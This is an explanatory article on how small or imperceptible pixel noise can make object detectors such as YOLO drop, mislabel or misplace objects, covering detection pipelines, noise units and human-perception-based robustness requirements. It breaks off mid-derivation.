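# Imperceptible Input Noise as a Failure Mode of Object Detectors Such as YOLO

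## How a detector reports an object, and how noise is measured

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers use detectors in driver assistance, surveillance, aerial imaging, medicine and factory inspection, often with a model from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. Small changes to an image's pixel values, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can make a detector lose an object it had found, mislabel it, or draw a box where there is no object. The changes may come from the camera's electronics or from someone who computed them to cause the failure. Both kinds make it harder to show that a vehicle with a detector is safe, because the detector's usual accuracy score can stay almost the same even when it stops detecting individual objects.

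### From pixels to candidate boxes

A colour image reaches the detector as a grid of pixels, each with one value for red, one for green and one for blue. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is called a grey level. Ultralytics, the company that publishes several recent YOLO versions, has current software that by default scales the image to fit a 640 by 640 pixel square, so the network receives up to 1,228,800 values.

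In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and trained a network to predict two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Five numbers describe each box: the two coordinates of its centre, its width, its height and a confidence score. They trained the confidence score to equal the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by a measure of how well the box fits the object. For each cell, the network also predicts the probability of each class, given that the cell contains an object. Multiplying a class probability by a box's confidence gives the box's score for that class, such as "person".

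The number of candidates has since grown a great deal. Ultralytics' glossary entry *Detection Head*, which covers the network's last layers, counts 8,400 for a 640-pixel image, with one box per cell across three grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells. The fine grid detects small objects and the coarse one detects large objects. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, count 25,200 for a layout with three boxes per cell. Versions up to YOLOv5 predict a separate score for whether a box contains an object, while later ones use only the class scores.

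Nearly all of these candidates are useless. Most cells cover background such as road, sky or wall, and where there is an object, several neighbouring cells produce almost the same box. Two clean-up steps reduce the thousands of candidates to a handful.

The software first applies a confidence threshold, discarding every box whose score is below a fixed value. Ultralytics sets this value to 0.25 by default, and Liu and colleagues use the same figure, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer it. Lowering the threshold lets the detector report more objects but also more false boxes, and the right balance depends on the images. *Automated Dislocation Detection in Electron Channelling Contrast Imaging* (2026) describes a YOLOv8 model that counts crystal defects in microscope pictures. Lowering its threshold from 0.25 to 0.025 raised the counting accuracy from 90.8% to 99.3%, while at least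 96.8% of the reported defects were real. According to the paper, the same result is unlikely on images where more things resemble the target.

The second step measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not touch score 0. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. At an offset of 20 pixels, the IoU falls to 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33. The same offset lowers the IoU more when the object is smaller. For a distant pedestrian only 8 pixels wide, an offset of 2 pixels is enough to lower it to 0.6.

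Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates. For each class, it ranks the remaining boxes by confidence, keeps the top one, deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it reaches a limit, and repeats with the next remaining box. Liu and colleagues set the limit at 0.45, a common choice. Ultralytics currently defaults to 0.5 and outputs at most 300 boxes per image.

YOLO26, the current Ultralytics version, also has a second set of output layers that is trained to give one box per object and does not need NMS. Ultralytics turns it off by default because using NMS is slightly more accurate on COCO, a large public collection of labelled everyday photographs. The confidence threshold applies with or without NMS.

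### Two ways to lose a pedestrian

Both clean-up steps are all-or-nothing, and this is where a small change can do its damage. Suppose that a pedestrian at dusk has a single usable box, with a confidence of 0.26. The box passes the threshold of 0.25 and the pedestrian is in the output. Now add faint noise, and let the network compute 0.24 for the same box in the same place. The picture looks as it did before and the score has moved by 0.02, but the pedestrian is gone. The program that plans the braking receives only the list of boxes that passed, so to that program a pedestrian at 0.24 and an empty road are the same thing. At a starting score of 0.90 the same drop would have changed nothing. (Scores can also fall much further than this, because tiny changes to a great many pixel values add up inside the network.)

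NMS can lose an object even when its scores are well above the threshold. Suppose the pedestrian's true box runs from column 0 to column 40, box A from 4 to 44, and box B from 16 to 56, all with the same top and bottom edges. Box A fits the pedestrian well, with an IoU of 36 / 44 = 0.82. Box B fits badly, with an IoU of 24 / 56 = 0.43. The IoU between A and B is 28 / 52 = 0.54, which is above the NMS limit, so NMS keeps only the higher-scoring box. In the original image, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.60, so NMS keeps A. If noise changes the scores to 0.60 for A and 0.61 for B, NMS keeps B and deletes A. Evaluators usually require an IoU of at least 0.5, so they count the pedestrian as missed, even though the network produced a well-fitting box with a score of 0.60.

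Liu and colleagues generalize this. A good box is safe only if no other box of the same class does all of the following: passes the threshold, scores at least as high as the good box, overlaps it enough to reach the NMS limit, and fits the object too poorly to count.

Detectors probably miss far more objects because the score falls below the threshold than because a rival box wins at NMS. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced missed objects to the stage that lost them in two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. On COCO images without added noise, with a score threshold of 0.3, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of all objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. In 58% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 78% of RetinaNet's, the network placed a box well but gave no class a score above the threshold. A badly placed rival won at NMS in about 7% of each detector's misses. On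 pictures that robots took underground, low scores accounted for 83% to 95% of misses. Neither detector is a YOLO model, though RetinaNet also works in a single pass, and noise could shift the proportions.

### Four failures

Detectors miss many objects even in clean images, so a study of noise has to compare each altered image with its original. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts detector errors by class and IoU, and its thresholds define most of the failures below.

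| Failure | What the output for the changed image contains |
|---|---|
| Object disappearance | No correct box for an object that had one in the original image |
| Wrong class | A box with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object, but the wrong label |
| False appearance | A new box with an IoU of at most 0.1 with every real object |
| Displaced box | A box with the right label, but an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with the object |

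A box is correct if it has the right class and its IoU with the true box is at least τ, usually 0.5. Liu and colleagues express object disappearance as a formula. It takes the IoU of each box in the final output with the true box, or zero if the class is wrong, and the object has disappeared if the largest of these values is below τ.

This means the rows of the table overlap. A pedestrian whose only box is labelled "bicycle" has the wrong class and, by this definition, has also disappeared. So has the pedestrian in the NMS example, whose box is only displaced. Two studies that both report a "disappearance rate" may therefore have counted different events. The difference can matter on the road, because a planning program may still brake for a mislabelled or shifted box but has nothing to brake for when no box is left.

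A displaced box can result from the class scores rather than from a misjudged position. Miller and colleagues found that the class scores caused most errors of this type, as when a badly placed box scores higher than a good one.

### What the average score measures

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that have a correct box. Both depend on the confidence threshold, so researchers prefer mean average precision (mAP), a score that covers all thresholds.

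Researchers compute mean average precision (mAP) one class at a time. They collect all the predicted boxes for a class from the whole test set, sort them from highest to lowest confidence, and calculate precision and recall after each box. They then plot precision against recall and smooth the curve so that precision never rises as recall grows. The area under the curve is the average precision for that class, and the mAP is the mean over all classes. The COCO version also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95.

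For example, a detector might report four boxes on a test set with three pedestrians, with scores of 0.90 (correct), 0.70 (correct), 0.40 (false) and 0.26 (correct). As the boxes are counted in order of score, precision is 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and recall is 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1. Each pedestrian accounts for a third of the recall axis, so the average precision, which is the area under the precision-recall curve, is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.917.

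If noise lowers the last score from 0.26 to 0.24, the order of the boxes stays the same. The precision and recall values used to calculate average precision therefore don't change, and average precision is still 0.917. At the working threshold of 0.25, however, recall drops from three of three pedestrians to two of three. This can happen because evaluations usually keep boxes that score far below the threshold in use. YOLO validation software commonly keeps boxes with scores as low as 0.001. Adeniji et al. (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, kept all boxes scoring at least 0.10 for their error analysis.

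mAP can also hide lost objects because a test set contains so many. The COCO validation images that Miller and colleagues used contain 36,335 objects, so losing one pedestrian barely changes the average. Noise also raises some scores, and a newly detected object can offset a lost one. A stable mAP under noise suggests that the ranking of boxes across the test set has held up, but it doesn't show which individual objects the detector still reports.

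### Gaussian noise and its units

The simplest model of camera noise adds an independent random number to every pixel value. In additive Gaussian noise these numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. About two thirds of the values then move by less than σ, and about one in twenty by more than 2σ. Some results land below 0 or above 255, where an image cannot store them, and the software clips them to the nearest end of the range. Nabahirwa, Song and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models*, who tested detectors on underwater pictures, use this formula with σ = 10:

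noisy value = clip(original value + n, 0, 255), where n is drawn from N(0, σ²)

Noisy pixel values are usually clipped to the valid range, so a dark value of 3 with a draw of −10 becomes 0 rather than −7. Clipped noise is therefore weaker in very dark and very bright areas. The *random_noise* function in scikit-image, a widely used Python library, clips by default, but users can turn this off. Rounding removes a little more noise, since a draw smaller than half a grey level disappears when the image is saved to an ordinary file.

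A value for σ means little without its scale. Some authors use pixel values from 0 to 255, others divide these by 255 to get values from 0 to 1, and some give the variance, which is σ squared. Multiplying σ by 255 converts it from the 0 to 1 scale to grey levels, but if the source gives a variance, its square root must be taken first. A variance of 0.001 on the 0 to 1 scale is thus σ = √0.001 ≈ 0.032, or about 8 grey levels. Mistaking 0.001 for σ gives about a quarter of a grey level, which is about 32 times too small, and rounding to whole grey levels would remove nearly all of that noise.

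The mistake is easy to make because common software tools specify noise in different ways. PyTorch's *GaussianNoise* takes σ on the 0 to 1 scale, with a default of 0.1. The scikit-image function takes a variance, so the sample code in O'Reilly's *Adding random Gaussian noise to images* squares σ before passing it on. Albumentations' *GaussNoise* takes σ as a fraction of the maximum value, by default between 0.2 and 0.44, which is 51 to 112 grey levels. An Albumentations example for another version of the same function uses variances of 50 to 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, which give a σ of only 7 to 10 grey levels. The scale can change even within one paper. Nabahirwa and colleagues use σ = 10 grey levels in one test, and in another they add noise with σ = 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale three times. Variances add, so ignoring clipping, the total σ in the second test is 0.05 × √3 = 0.087, or 22 grey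 levels, about twice that in the first.

### Other ways to state the size of a change

Gaussian noise has no firm limit on how much it can change a single pixel value. Studies of attacks and of mathematical proofs need such a limit, so they use the perturbation bound ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, written as a fraction of 255. With ε = 1/255, no value changes by more than one grey level. Liu and colleagues test bounds of 1/255 and 2/255. A bound of ε = 8/255 is much stricter than Gaussian noise with σ = 8 grey levels. In a 640-pixel image, that noise changes some 56,000 values by more than 16 grey levels, and the largest change is typically around 40.

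The Euclidean length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel's colour values. It grows with the number of pixels, so it should be reported with the image size. On the 0 to 1 scale, moving every value of a 640×640 colour image by one grey level gives a length of √1,228,800 / 255 = 4.3. Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001 gives about 35. Switching one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 255 gives a length of just 1, although it exceeds any small limit ε on the change to each value.

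Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the average squared change with the full range of the scale:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared change)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. Changing every pixel by one grey level gives a PSNR of 48 dB. The table converts several of the settings above to PSNR, ignoring clipping.

| Noise as written | σ in grey levels | PSNR |
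|---|---|---|
| Variance 0.001, scale 0 to 1 | 8.1 | 30 dB |
| σ = 10, scale 0 to 255 (Nabahirwa and colleagues) | 10 | 28 dB |
| σ = 0.1, scale 0 to 1 (PyTorch default) | 25.5 | 20 dB |
| σ = 0.2 of the maximum (Albumentations, low end of default) | 51 | 14 dB |

None of these numbers settles whether a person would notice the change, which also depends on the picture and the viewing conditions.

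### Random noise, other corruptions and optimised changes

Random noise, blur, haze, compression and the black and white specks of a faulty transmission are all image changes that can occur without an attacker. They are usually called corruptions. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines corruptions as changes to an image's appearance that leave its content alone, and notes that they are not designed to fool a network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), a standard test for programs that assign one label to a whole image, applies 75 corruptions, with each type at five levels of severity. It measures the average probability, over images and corruptions, that the program still gives the right answer.

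An optimised perturbation, also called an adversarial perturbation, is found by searching for the change within a given ε that does the most harm to a particular detector's output on a particular image. The search often involves calculating, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the object's score. The result can look like faint noise and stay within the same bound, but a test with it measures the worst case rather than the typical case that random noise measures.

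A detector's performance under random noise can differ enormously from its performance under the worst possible noise. If every value in a 640 by 640 RGB image may go up or down by exactly one grey level, there are 2 to the power of 1,228,800 possible patterns. If an engineer tries a million random patterns and the detector never misses the pedestrian, that is good evidence that misses are rare under that kind of noise, but almost all of the patterns remain untested. An attacker who finds a single harmful pattern has proved that one exists, though a camera may practically never produce it by accident.

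## A YOLOv4 demonstration and the study of what people can see

Random noise is a milder test than an attacker's search, but a single draw of it can change a detector's output. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020), Hu, Salay and colleagues added Gaussian noise to one street photograph and compared YOLOv4's output before and after. The test illustrated their proposal for specifying what a detector must do. Engineers who build safety-critical software normally write down what each component must do and then check it, but nobody can write an exact definition of a pedestrian, which is why detectors learn from examples. Hu and colleagues suggested using human perception as the reference instead. If a change to an image does not affect what a person perceives, it should not affect the detector either.

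### One photograph, one draw of noise

They turned this idea into a testable rule in three steps. An engineer first picks a kind of change that people cope with, according to research on vision. Some of these changes should leave the output as it was, while others should change it in a matching way. If the scene shifts ten pixels to the left, for example, every box should do the same and keep its label and size. Added noise belongs to the first group, so the detector should report exactly the same objects as before. The engineer then writes the change as a formula, which here is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and an adjustable variance. Finally, the engineer finds the range by raising the variance until a person would see the difference.

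Hu and colleagues used the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR), a formula that compares two images and estimates whether the difference is visible, instead of asking people. Their photograph came from Berkeley DeepDrive, a large collection of driving scenes. By VSNR, the noise was invisible at every variance from 0 to 0.067, so the rule required YOLOv4 to give the same output throughout that interval.

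Hu and colleagues ran YOLOv4 on the image with noise added at a variance of 0.001, close to the bottom of the range. The detector now labelled a sign between the traffic lights and a red building as a "traffic light", and it drew a box around a car below the sign that it had missed in the original. They concluded that such mistakes could be deadly in automated driving and that using this version of YOLO "would be unsafe".

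The rule allows no exceptions, so one counterexample is enough to show that YOLOv4 breaks it. How often it does so is a separate question. If the group chose the photograph and the noise before seeing any results, a failure on the only attempt makes a failure rate below 5% unlikely for that photograph, because at such a rate fewer than one draw in twenty would fail. That inference does not hold if they tried many combinations and published the most striking one, and they do not say how many they tried. The test also gives no information about other photographs. A few hundred draws on a few hundred images would have given an actual rate.

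The noise did not make any object disappear. The false traffic light is a real error, but the new car box is an improvement, and the rule counts it as a violation only because the output changed. YOLOv4 missed the car in the clean picture, presumably because its score was just under the confidence threshold, and a little noise lifted it over. The same noise can push another car's score below the threshold, as with the pedestrian at 0.26 in the previous section.

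Going from "broke the rule" to "unsafe" takes more argument than Hu and colleagues give. A box labelled "traffic light" would stop a car only if the driving program also read a colour from it and kept detecting it for more than one frame, and the group tested the detector on a single still picture.

### How visible the noise was

The measure in *VSNR* (Chandler and Hemami, 2007) has two stages. The first splits the image into layers of coarse and fine detail and estimates how strong a distortion must be before a viewer can detect it in that picture. This threshold depends on the picture's content because textures such as foliage or gravel hide noise that would stand out in a clear sky, an effect called masking. If the distortion is below the estimated threshold, VSNR is infinite, meaning "no visible difference". The second stage grades distortions above the threshold.

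Hu and colleagues never state the scale of their variances, and whether the noise is invisible depends on that scale. The table converts their two variances under three possible interpretations of the scale.

| Reading of the numbers | Noise in the test (0.001) | Upper limit of "invisible" (0.067) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, pixel values from 0 to 1 | σ = 8 grey levels, 30 dB | σ = 66 grey levels, 12 dB |
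| Variance, pixel values from 0 to 255 | σ = 0.03 grey levels; no stored value changes | σ = 0.26 grey levels; about 5% of values change by one level |
| Standard deviation, pixel values from 0 to 1 | σ = 0.26 grey levels; about 5% of values change by one level | σ = 17 grey levels, 23 dB |

The first reading is the most likely, since image libraries that ask for a variance, such as scikit-image, usually work on the 0 to 1 scale. But under this reading, the upper limit cannot be right. At σ = 66, about a third of all pixel values change by more than a quarter of the full range, which covers the street in static that any viewer would notice.

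The second reading makes the upper limit plausible but the test meaningless, because rounding would completely remove noise with σ = 0.03 grey levels and YOLOv4 would have received the same picture twice. Even if the group fed unrounded values to the network, only the detection of an object almost exactly at the threshold would have changed. The third reading assumes that the group wrote "variance" but meant standard deviation. The test noise would then be invisible, which would make the result more impressive, but most people would still see noise at the upper limit as grain.

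So no reading comfortably supports both halves of the claim, and on the most likely reading, VSNR rated noise as imperceptible when it should have rated it as visible. A formula like this also requires details of the screen and the viewing distance, because grain that is obvious at arm's length is invisible from across a room, but Hu and colleagues give neither.

VSNR's general track record does not settle the matter. Zhang's *Evaluation of VSNR* compared it with people's quality ratings for several collections of damaged images, using a rank correlation in which 1 means that the formula and the people put the images in the same order. The correlation was 0.93 on LIVE but only 0.68 on TID2013. Both figures measure how well VSNR ranks images by quality, and a formula could rank them perfectly while still misplacing the threshold between visible and invisible damage.

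### When people notice a few grey levels

The test itself used the much weaker noise at 0.001, which is probably about 8 grey levels. Three papers examine how easily people can see changes of roughly that size. All three used optimised perturbations with a firm limit on how much each pixel could change, so their numbers apply only approximately to Gaussian noise.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people notice alterations to an image. People almost always missed the smallest changes and noticed changes of 4 and 8 grey levels at a "semi-consistent" rate. Redgrave and Czajka argue that resistance to the smallest changes deserves more attention than it gets, because researchers usually test changes of 8 grey levels, and a person might notice them.

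*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) presents a method that makes such changes to portraits and paintings so that image generators cannot learn a person's face or an artist's style from them. The method is useful only if the owner cannot see the changes. According to the paper, changes limited to 4 grey levels are imperceptible, while much looser limits, such as the 26 and 32 levels of two earlier methods, tend to leave noise that people easily see.

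People in the third study rated the difference between images rather than trying to find it. For *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), which attacks programs that locate a person's joints, 36 people compared 31 pairs of images with the original on the left. They gave each pair a 1 if the two images looked alike, a 2 if they saw a difference that did not annoy them and a 3 if the difference annoyed them. The average rating stayed below 2 when changes were limited to 1, 2, 4 or 8 grey levels and rose above 2.5 for limits of 16 and 32. Some people may still have seen a difference when the average was below 2, since a mix of 1s and 2s gives the same result. Changes of up to 8 levels were enough to severely degrade every pose program in the study.

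Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed some changes of 4 grey levels, a size that the paper on portraits and paintings calls imperceptible. Differences in the images and viewing conditions could easily explain the disagreement. Larson and Chandler (2010), in *Most apparent distortion*, observe that when a distortion is barely visible, people look for it, often by comparing the two pictures point by point. How well this works depends on how the experimenter presents the pictures. Au, Allison and Wilcox (2025) found that people detected more artefacts in 3D images and video with flicker, where the original and altered versions alternate in the same place, than without it. They regard flicker as a conservative test that is very unlikely to miss anything visible in normal viewing but also reveals flaws that may never bother anyone.

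A rough comparison suggests that the noise in the YOLOv4 photograph is easy to miss but not invisible. A change limited to 8 grey levels has a mean squared value of at most 64. Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001 has a mean squared value of 65, and nearly a third of its values go beyond 8 levels. Its overall strength therefore matches that of the strongest possible change at the 8-level limit, which some people notice and others do not. Someone glancing at the noisy street would probably see nothing odd, but someone switching back and forth between the original and noisy versions would probably see the sky shimmer.

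### Noise that people see and ignore

This correction weakens the proposal less than it might seem, because Hu and colleagues' 2020 paper already distinguished changes that people cannot see from visible changes that leave the objects recognisable. The first kind needs no further argument, since it cannot alter what anyone perceives. The second kind requires evidence that people can still recognise the objects. For example, a grainy photograph of a car still obviously shows a car, so a detector that fails to detect it has done worse than a person would, however visible the grain is.

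The group measured this second limit two years later in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022). They started with a safety checklist of 1,470 ways computer vision can go wrong, kept the 954 that apply to single images, and matched those with the image changes available in two software collections. This left eight changes: altered colour values, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

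Each of the eight kinds of change has its own kind of setting, and the same setting can affect two photographs differently. For example, extra brightness washes out a sunny street but makes a dark one easier to see. The group therefore measured every change on one scale, the visual change Δv, which combines VSNR with visual information fidelity (VIF). VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the altered image. A VIF of 1 means that all of it survives, and a value above 1 means that the image has become clearer, as can happen when contrast rises.

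Δv = 0, if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1

Δv = 1 − VIF, in all other cases

The group now used VSNR only to separate invisible changes from visible ones, and graded the visible ones with VIF. In later work, the group dropped VSNR from the definition.

About 2,000 people then took part through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that stopped the brain from processing it further, and chose between "car" and "not a car". For each of the eight changes, the group prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Five people judged each image, giving 40,000 answers for the altered images and 40,000 for the originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same image.

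The group sorted the pairs by Δv and used a statistical test to find where people's answers became significantly worse than on the originals. For Gaussian noise, that point was a Δv of 0.91, which corresponds to a VIF of 0.09. People could therefore still tell cars from other things in a fifth of a second when, by this measure, more than nine tenths of the visual information was gone. They tolerated noise better than most of the other changes. The limit was 0.87 for brightness, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for colour jitter, and was higher only for JPEG compression (0.94) and defocus blur (0.98).

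People can see noise over a wide range, from the first visible grain up to a Δv of 0.91, without being misled by it. The noise in the street photograph test falls at the very bottom of that range or just below it. It is reasonable to expect YOLOv4 to cope with this noise when detecting a large, well-lit car in such a photograph, even though the claim that the noise is invisible does not hold up.

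### Two requirements and thirteen classifiers

Hu and colleagues derived two classes of requirement from the measured limits. The first, correctness-preservation, requires the program's average accuracy over all altered images up to the human limit to be at least as high as on the originals. The second, prediction-preservation, compares the program's answer on each altered image with its answer on the original. The program must keep its answer about as often across the whole range as it does under the mildest changes. This second check doesn't require labeled test images, because it ignores whether the answer was right.

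In a small example from the paper, a model meets the first requirement but fails the second. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, correctly labelled one of three original photographs and two of six brightened or darkened versions. Its accuracy was a third both times, so it met the first requirement. But one of the six altered versions got a different label from its original, while none of the three mildest did, so it failed the second. As with the stable mAP, the average stayed the same while an individual answer changed.

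The second requirement is also milder than the 2020 rule, which required an identical output every time. The 2022 version lets a program change some of its answers, as long as it does so no more often than under negligible changes. One altered detection in one photograph could violate the 2020 rule but not the 2022 version, which compares rates.

The group checked 13 image classifiers on the car task, some trained on ImageNet and some on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. None met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the margins make this result less damning than it sounds. The table gives the figures for the six classifiers tested with Gaussian noise, in order of their accuracy on an existing corruption benchmark. A positive shortfall means the classifier missed the requirement.

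| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy with noise | Shortfall in accuracy | Shortfall in answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resnext101_a+d | 99.70% | 99.59% | 0.11 points | 0.10 points |
| aug+deep | 99.58% | 99.42% | 0.16 points | −0.01 points |
| deepaugment | 99.63% | 99.37% | 0.26 points | 0.01 points |
| ANT_SIN | 99.53% | 99.35% | 0.18 points | −0.02 points |
| Speckle_Model | 99.58% | 99.16% | 0.42 points | 0.08 points |
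| ResNet50 | 99.53% | 99.08% | 0.45 points | 0.11 points |

The worst of them lost less than half a percentage point over a range that ends in noise most people would call ruinous. ResNet50 could also hardly have passed the statistical test. Its accuracy fell short by 0.45 points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass, the shortfall plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less, but it was about 1.45. With that standard deviation, ResNet50 would have needed to be a full point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, which is impossible when it starts at 99.53%. Larger batches of test images would have reduced the uncertainty. ResNet50 failed the test under Gaussian noise, but that does not prove it falls short of people.

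The table offers weak evidence that accuracy and stability are separate qualities. The classifier with the highest accuracy under noise, resnext101_a+d, ranked fifth of six at keeping its answers unchanged. However, the differences are about a tenth of a point, and another sample of images might change the order. Telling cars from everything else is also an easy task, because with only two possible answers, a classifier can misread much of an image and still be right.

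A follow-up by Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, made the task harder by giving people 16 categories to choose from. It tested 7,718 people and 14 types of corruption. Under noise, people's accuracy declined slowly at first, then began to fall fast at a Δv of about 0.8. This is somewhat lower than the limit of 0.91 for cars, as expected when there are more wrong answers to choose from. None of the 21 networks matched human accuracy over the whole range of Gaussian noise, though the best three were more accurate than people above a Δv of 0.85, where the image is mostly noise.

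The comparison reversed when Δv was small, which is the range that matters most for imperceptible noise. There, all 21 networks kept their answers under Gaussian noise more consistently than people did. This is partly due to the experiment's design. No participant saw both versions of a picture, so a "changed" human answer may only reflect two people disagreeing about a picture they saw for 200 milliseconds. Still, the finding counts against any general claim that faint random noise confuses neural networks but not people. Such noise mostly doesn't confuse the networks, at least when they assign single labels to photographs with one main subject.

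Shen and colleagues also found that people responded in much the same way to Gaussian noise and to three other types: noise drawn evenly from a fixed range, the grain caused by low light, and scattered black and white specks. The type did affect the networks, most of which coped better with evenly distributed noise than with Gaussian noise, although the gap was clear only above a Δv of 0.8. A detector that tolerates one type of heavy noise may therefore not tolerate another, even if the two look the same on a screen.

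### From one label to boxes

A classifier gives one answer per image, while a detector must also say where each object is. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the requirements to detectors by splitting the task in two: finding the objects, and naming each object once its place is known. The probability of getting both right is the product of two probabilities, and the same holds for precision:

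precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of naming what was located

If 80 of 100 boxes are correctly placed on an object and 72 of those 80 have the right label, the precision is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The group ran separate experiments with people for locating objects and labeling them, each with its own time limit. Reusing the answers for harder tasks built on these two steps, such as outlining each object, can cut experiment time by 33%.

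Each half of the task, locating and naming, also has its own requirement. According to the project page *Reliability Requirements*, the group sets the limit by finding the visual change at which people's precision and recall each begin to fall, then taking the smaller of the two. A detector that meets both requirements also meets the one for the whole task, because the product of two scores cannot fall if neither score has fallen. But a detector can meet the requirement for the whole task without meeting both of the others. If locating rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while naming drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the product stays at 0.72, and the overall score does not show that the detector has become worse at telling a person from a post.

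Two detectors from Detectron2, a software library from Facebook's research group, both had an average precision of 0.39 for people on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs. But they had different scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well they met each requirement.

| Requirement | R101-C4-3x | R101-DC5-3x |
|---|---|---|
| Locating people | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Naming what was located | 0.84 | 0.73 |

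A buyer who compared only average precision would judge the two models equal. R101-DC5-3x might be the better choice for emergency braking, where missing a person matters more than mislabeling one. Even these scores are averages, because the standard test draws 50 batches of 200 images, according to *Download DecompoVision*.

DecompoVision also leaves out Gaussian noise, the change that started this line of work. Its experiments with people covered only artificial frost and brightness, as *Human Experiment* records, so they set no limit for how much Gaussian noise a detector should tolerate. The figure of 0.91 for recognising cars cannot simply be used instead. Hu and colleagues warned in 2022 that their limits hold only for images like the ones people had judged, and their own data support this. The limit for JPEG compression was 0.94 on ImageNet photographs but 0.60 on the 32 by 32 pixel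 pictures of CIFAR-10, and the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61. A distant pedestrian in a street scene may cover fewer pixels than a whole CIFAR-10 picture. People would probably lose sight of that pedestrian in much weaker noise than it takes to hide a car that fills the frame, so a fair requirement for a detector would have to start from that lower limit.

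## Why small noise can be enough: the theory

One sample of faint noise changed YOLOv4's output on a street photograph, yet most classifiers keep their answers under noise of that strength. Geometry can account for both. A 640 by 640 colour image can be written as a list of 1,228,800 numbers between 0 and 1, which is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A change to the image is a step in this space, with a direction and a Euclidean length. The detector reports a given pedestrian at some points and misses the pedestrian at others, and the photograph lies at some distance from the nearest point where the detector misses the pedestrian.

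Mean average precision is calculated from a detector's results on the test images themselves and does not measure this distance. A detector can therefore score well even if every test image is very close to one on which it fails.

### Random steps and the worst step

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that, for simple classifiers, resistance to random noise is clearly distinct from resistance to the worst possible change. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) calculated how much the two differ for a much wider range of classifiers.

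Suppose the border between success and failure is flat and the image lies at distance r from it. The smallest change that reaches the border is perpendicular to it and has length r. A random change of length L is mostly parallel to the border. The squares of its d components add up to L², and a random direction favours none of them, so each component is typically about L/√d in size. Only the component perpendicular to the border can bring the image closer to it, so a random change needs a length of roughly r√d to reach the border. For a 640×640 colour image, √d is about 1,109.

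The classifiers in the 2016 paper take smaller images, for which the factor is about 400. Random noise had to be clearly visible to change a cauliflower's label to "artichoke", while the worst-case change was invisible. The paper also covers cases between these two, in which an attacker can search only within m randomly chosen dimensions. The factor then drops to √(d/m), so a random 1% of the dimensions is enough to find a failure at ten times the minimum distance. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues changed a photograph's label by adding faint overlapping copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and the altered picture looked the same as the original.

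The proof requires a nearly flat border, and a smaller m requires a flatter one. The group could check flatness only on two-dimensional slices through the border. On four networks, with 1,000 images each, the measured lengths were on average within 10% of the prediction, but these tests went no lower than m = d/100 and did not include purely random noise. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) tested purely random noise on 200 ImageNet photographs with the classifier VGG-19, and the prediction was accurate there too.

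### From a failure rate to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry in reverse. They used the failure rate on noisy copies to infer how close the nearest failure is.

Take the flat wall again, at distance D from the clean image, and add Gaussian noise. The noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, so its component towards the wall is a single draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. A noisy copy fails if that draw exceeds D. With Φ(x) as the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x, the share of failures is p = Φ(−D/σ), and solving for D gives

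D = σ · |Φ⁻¹(p)|, for p below one half

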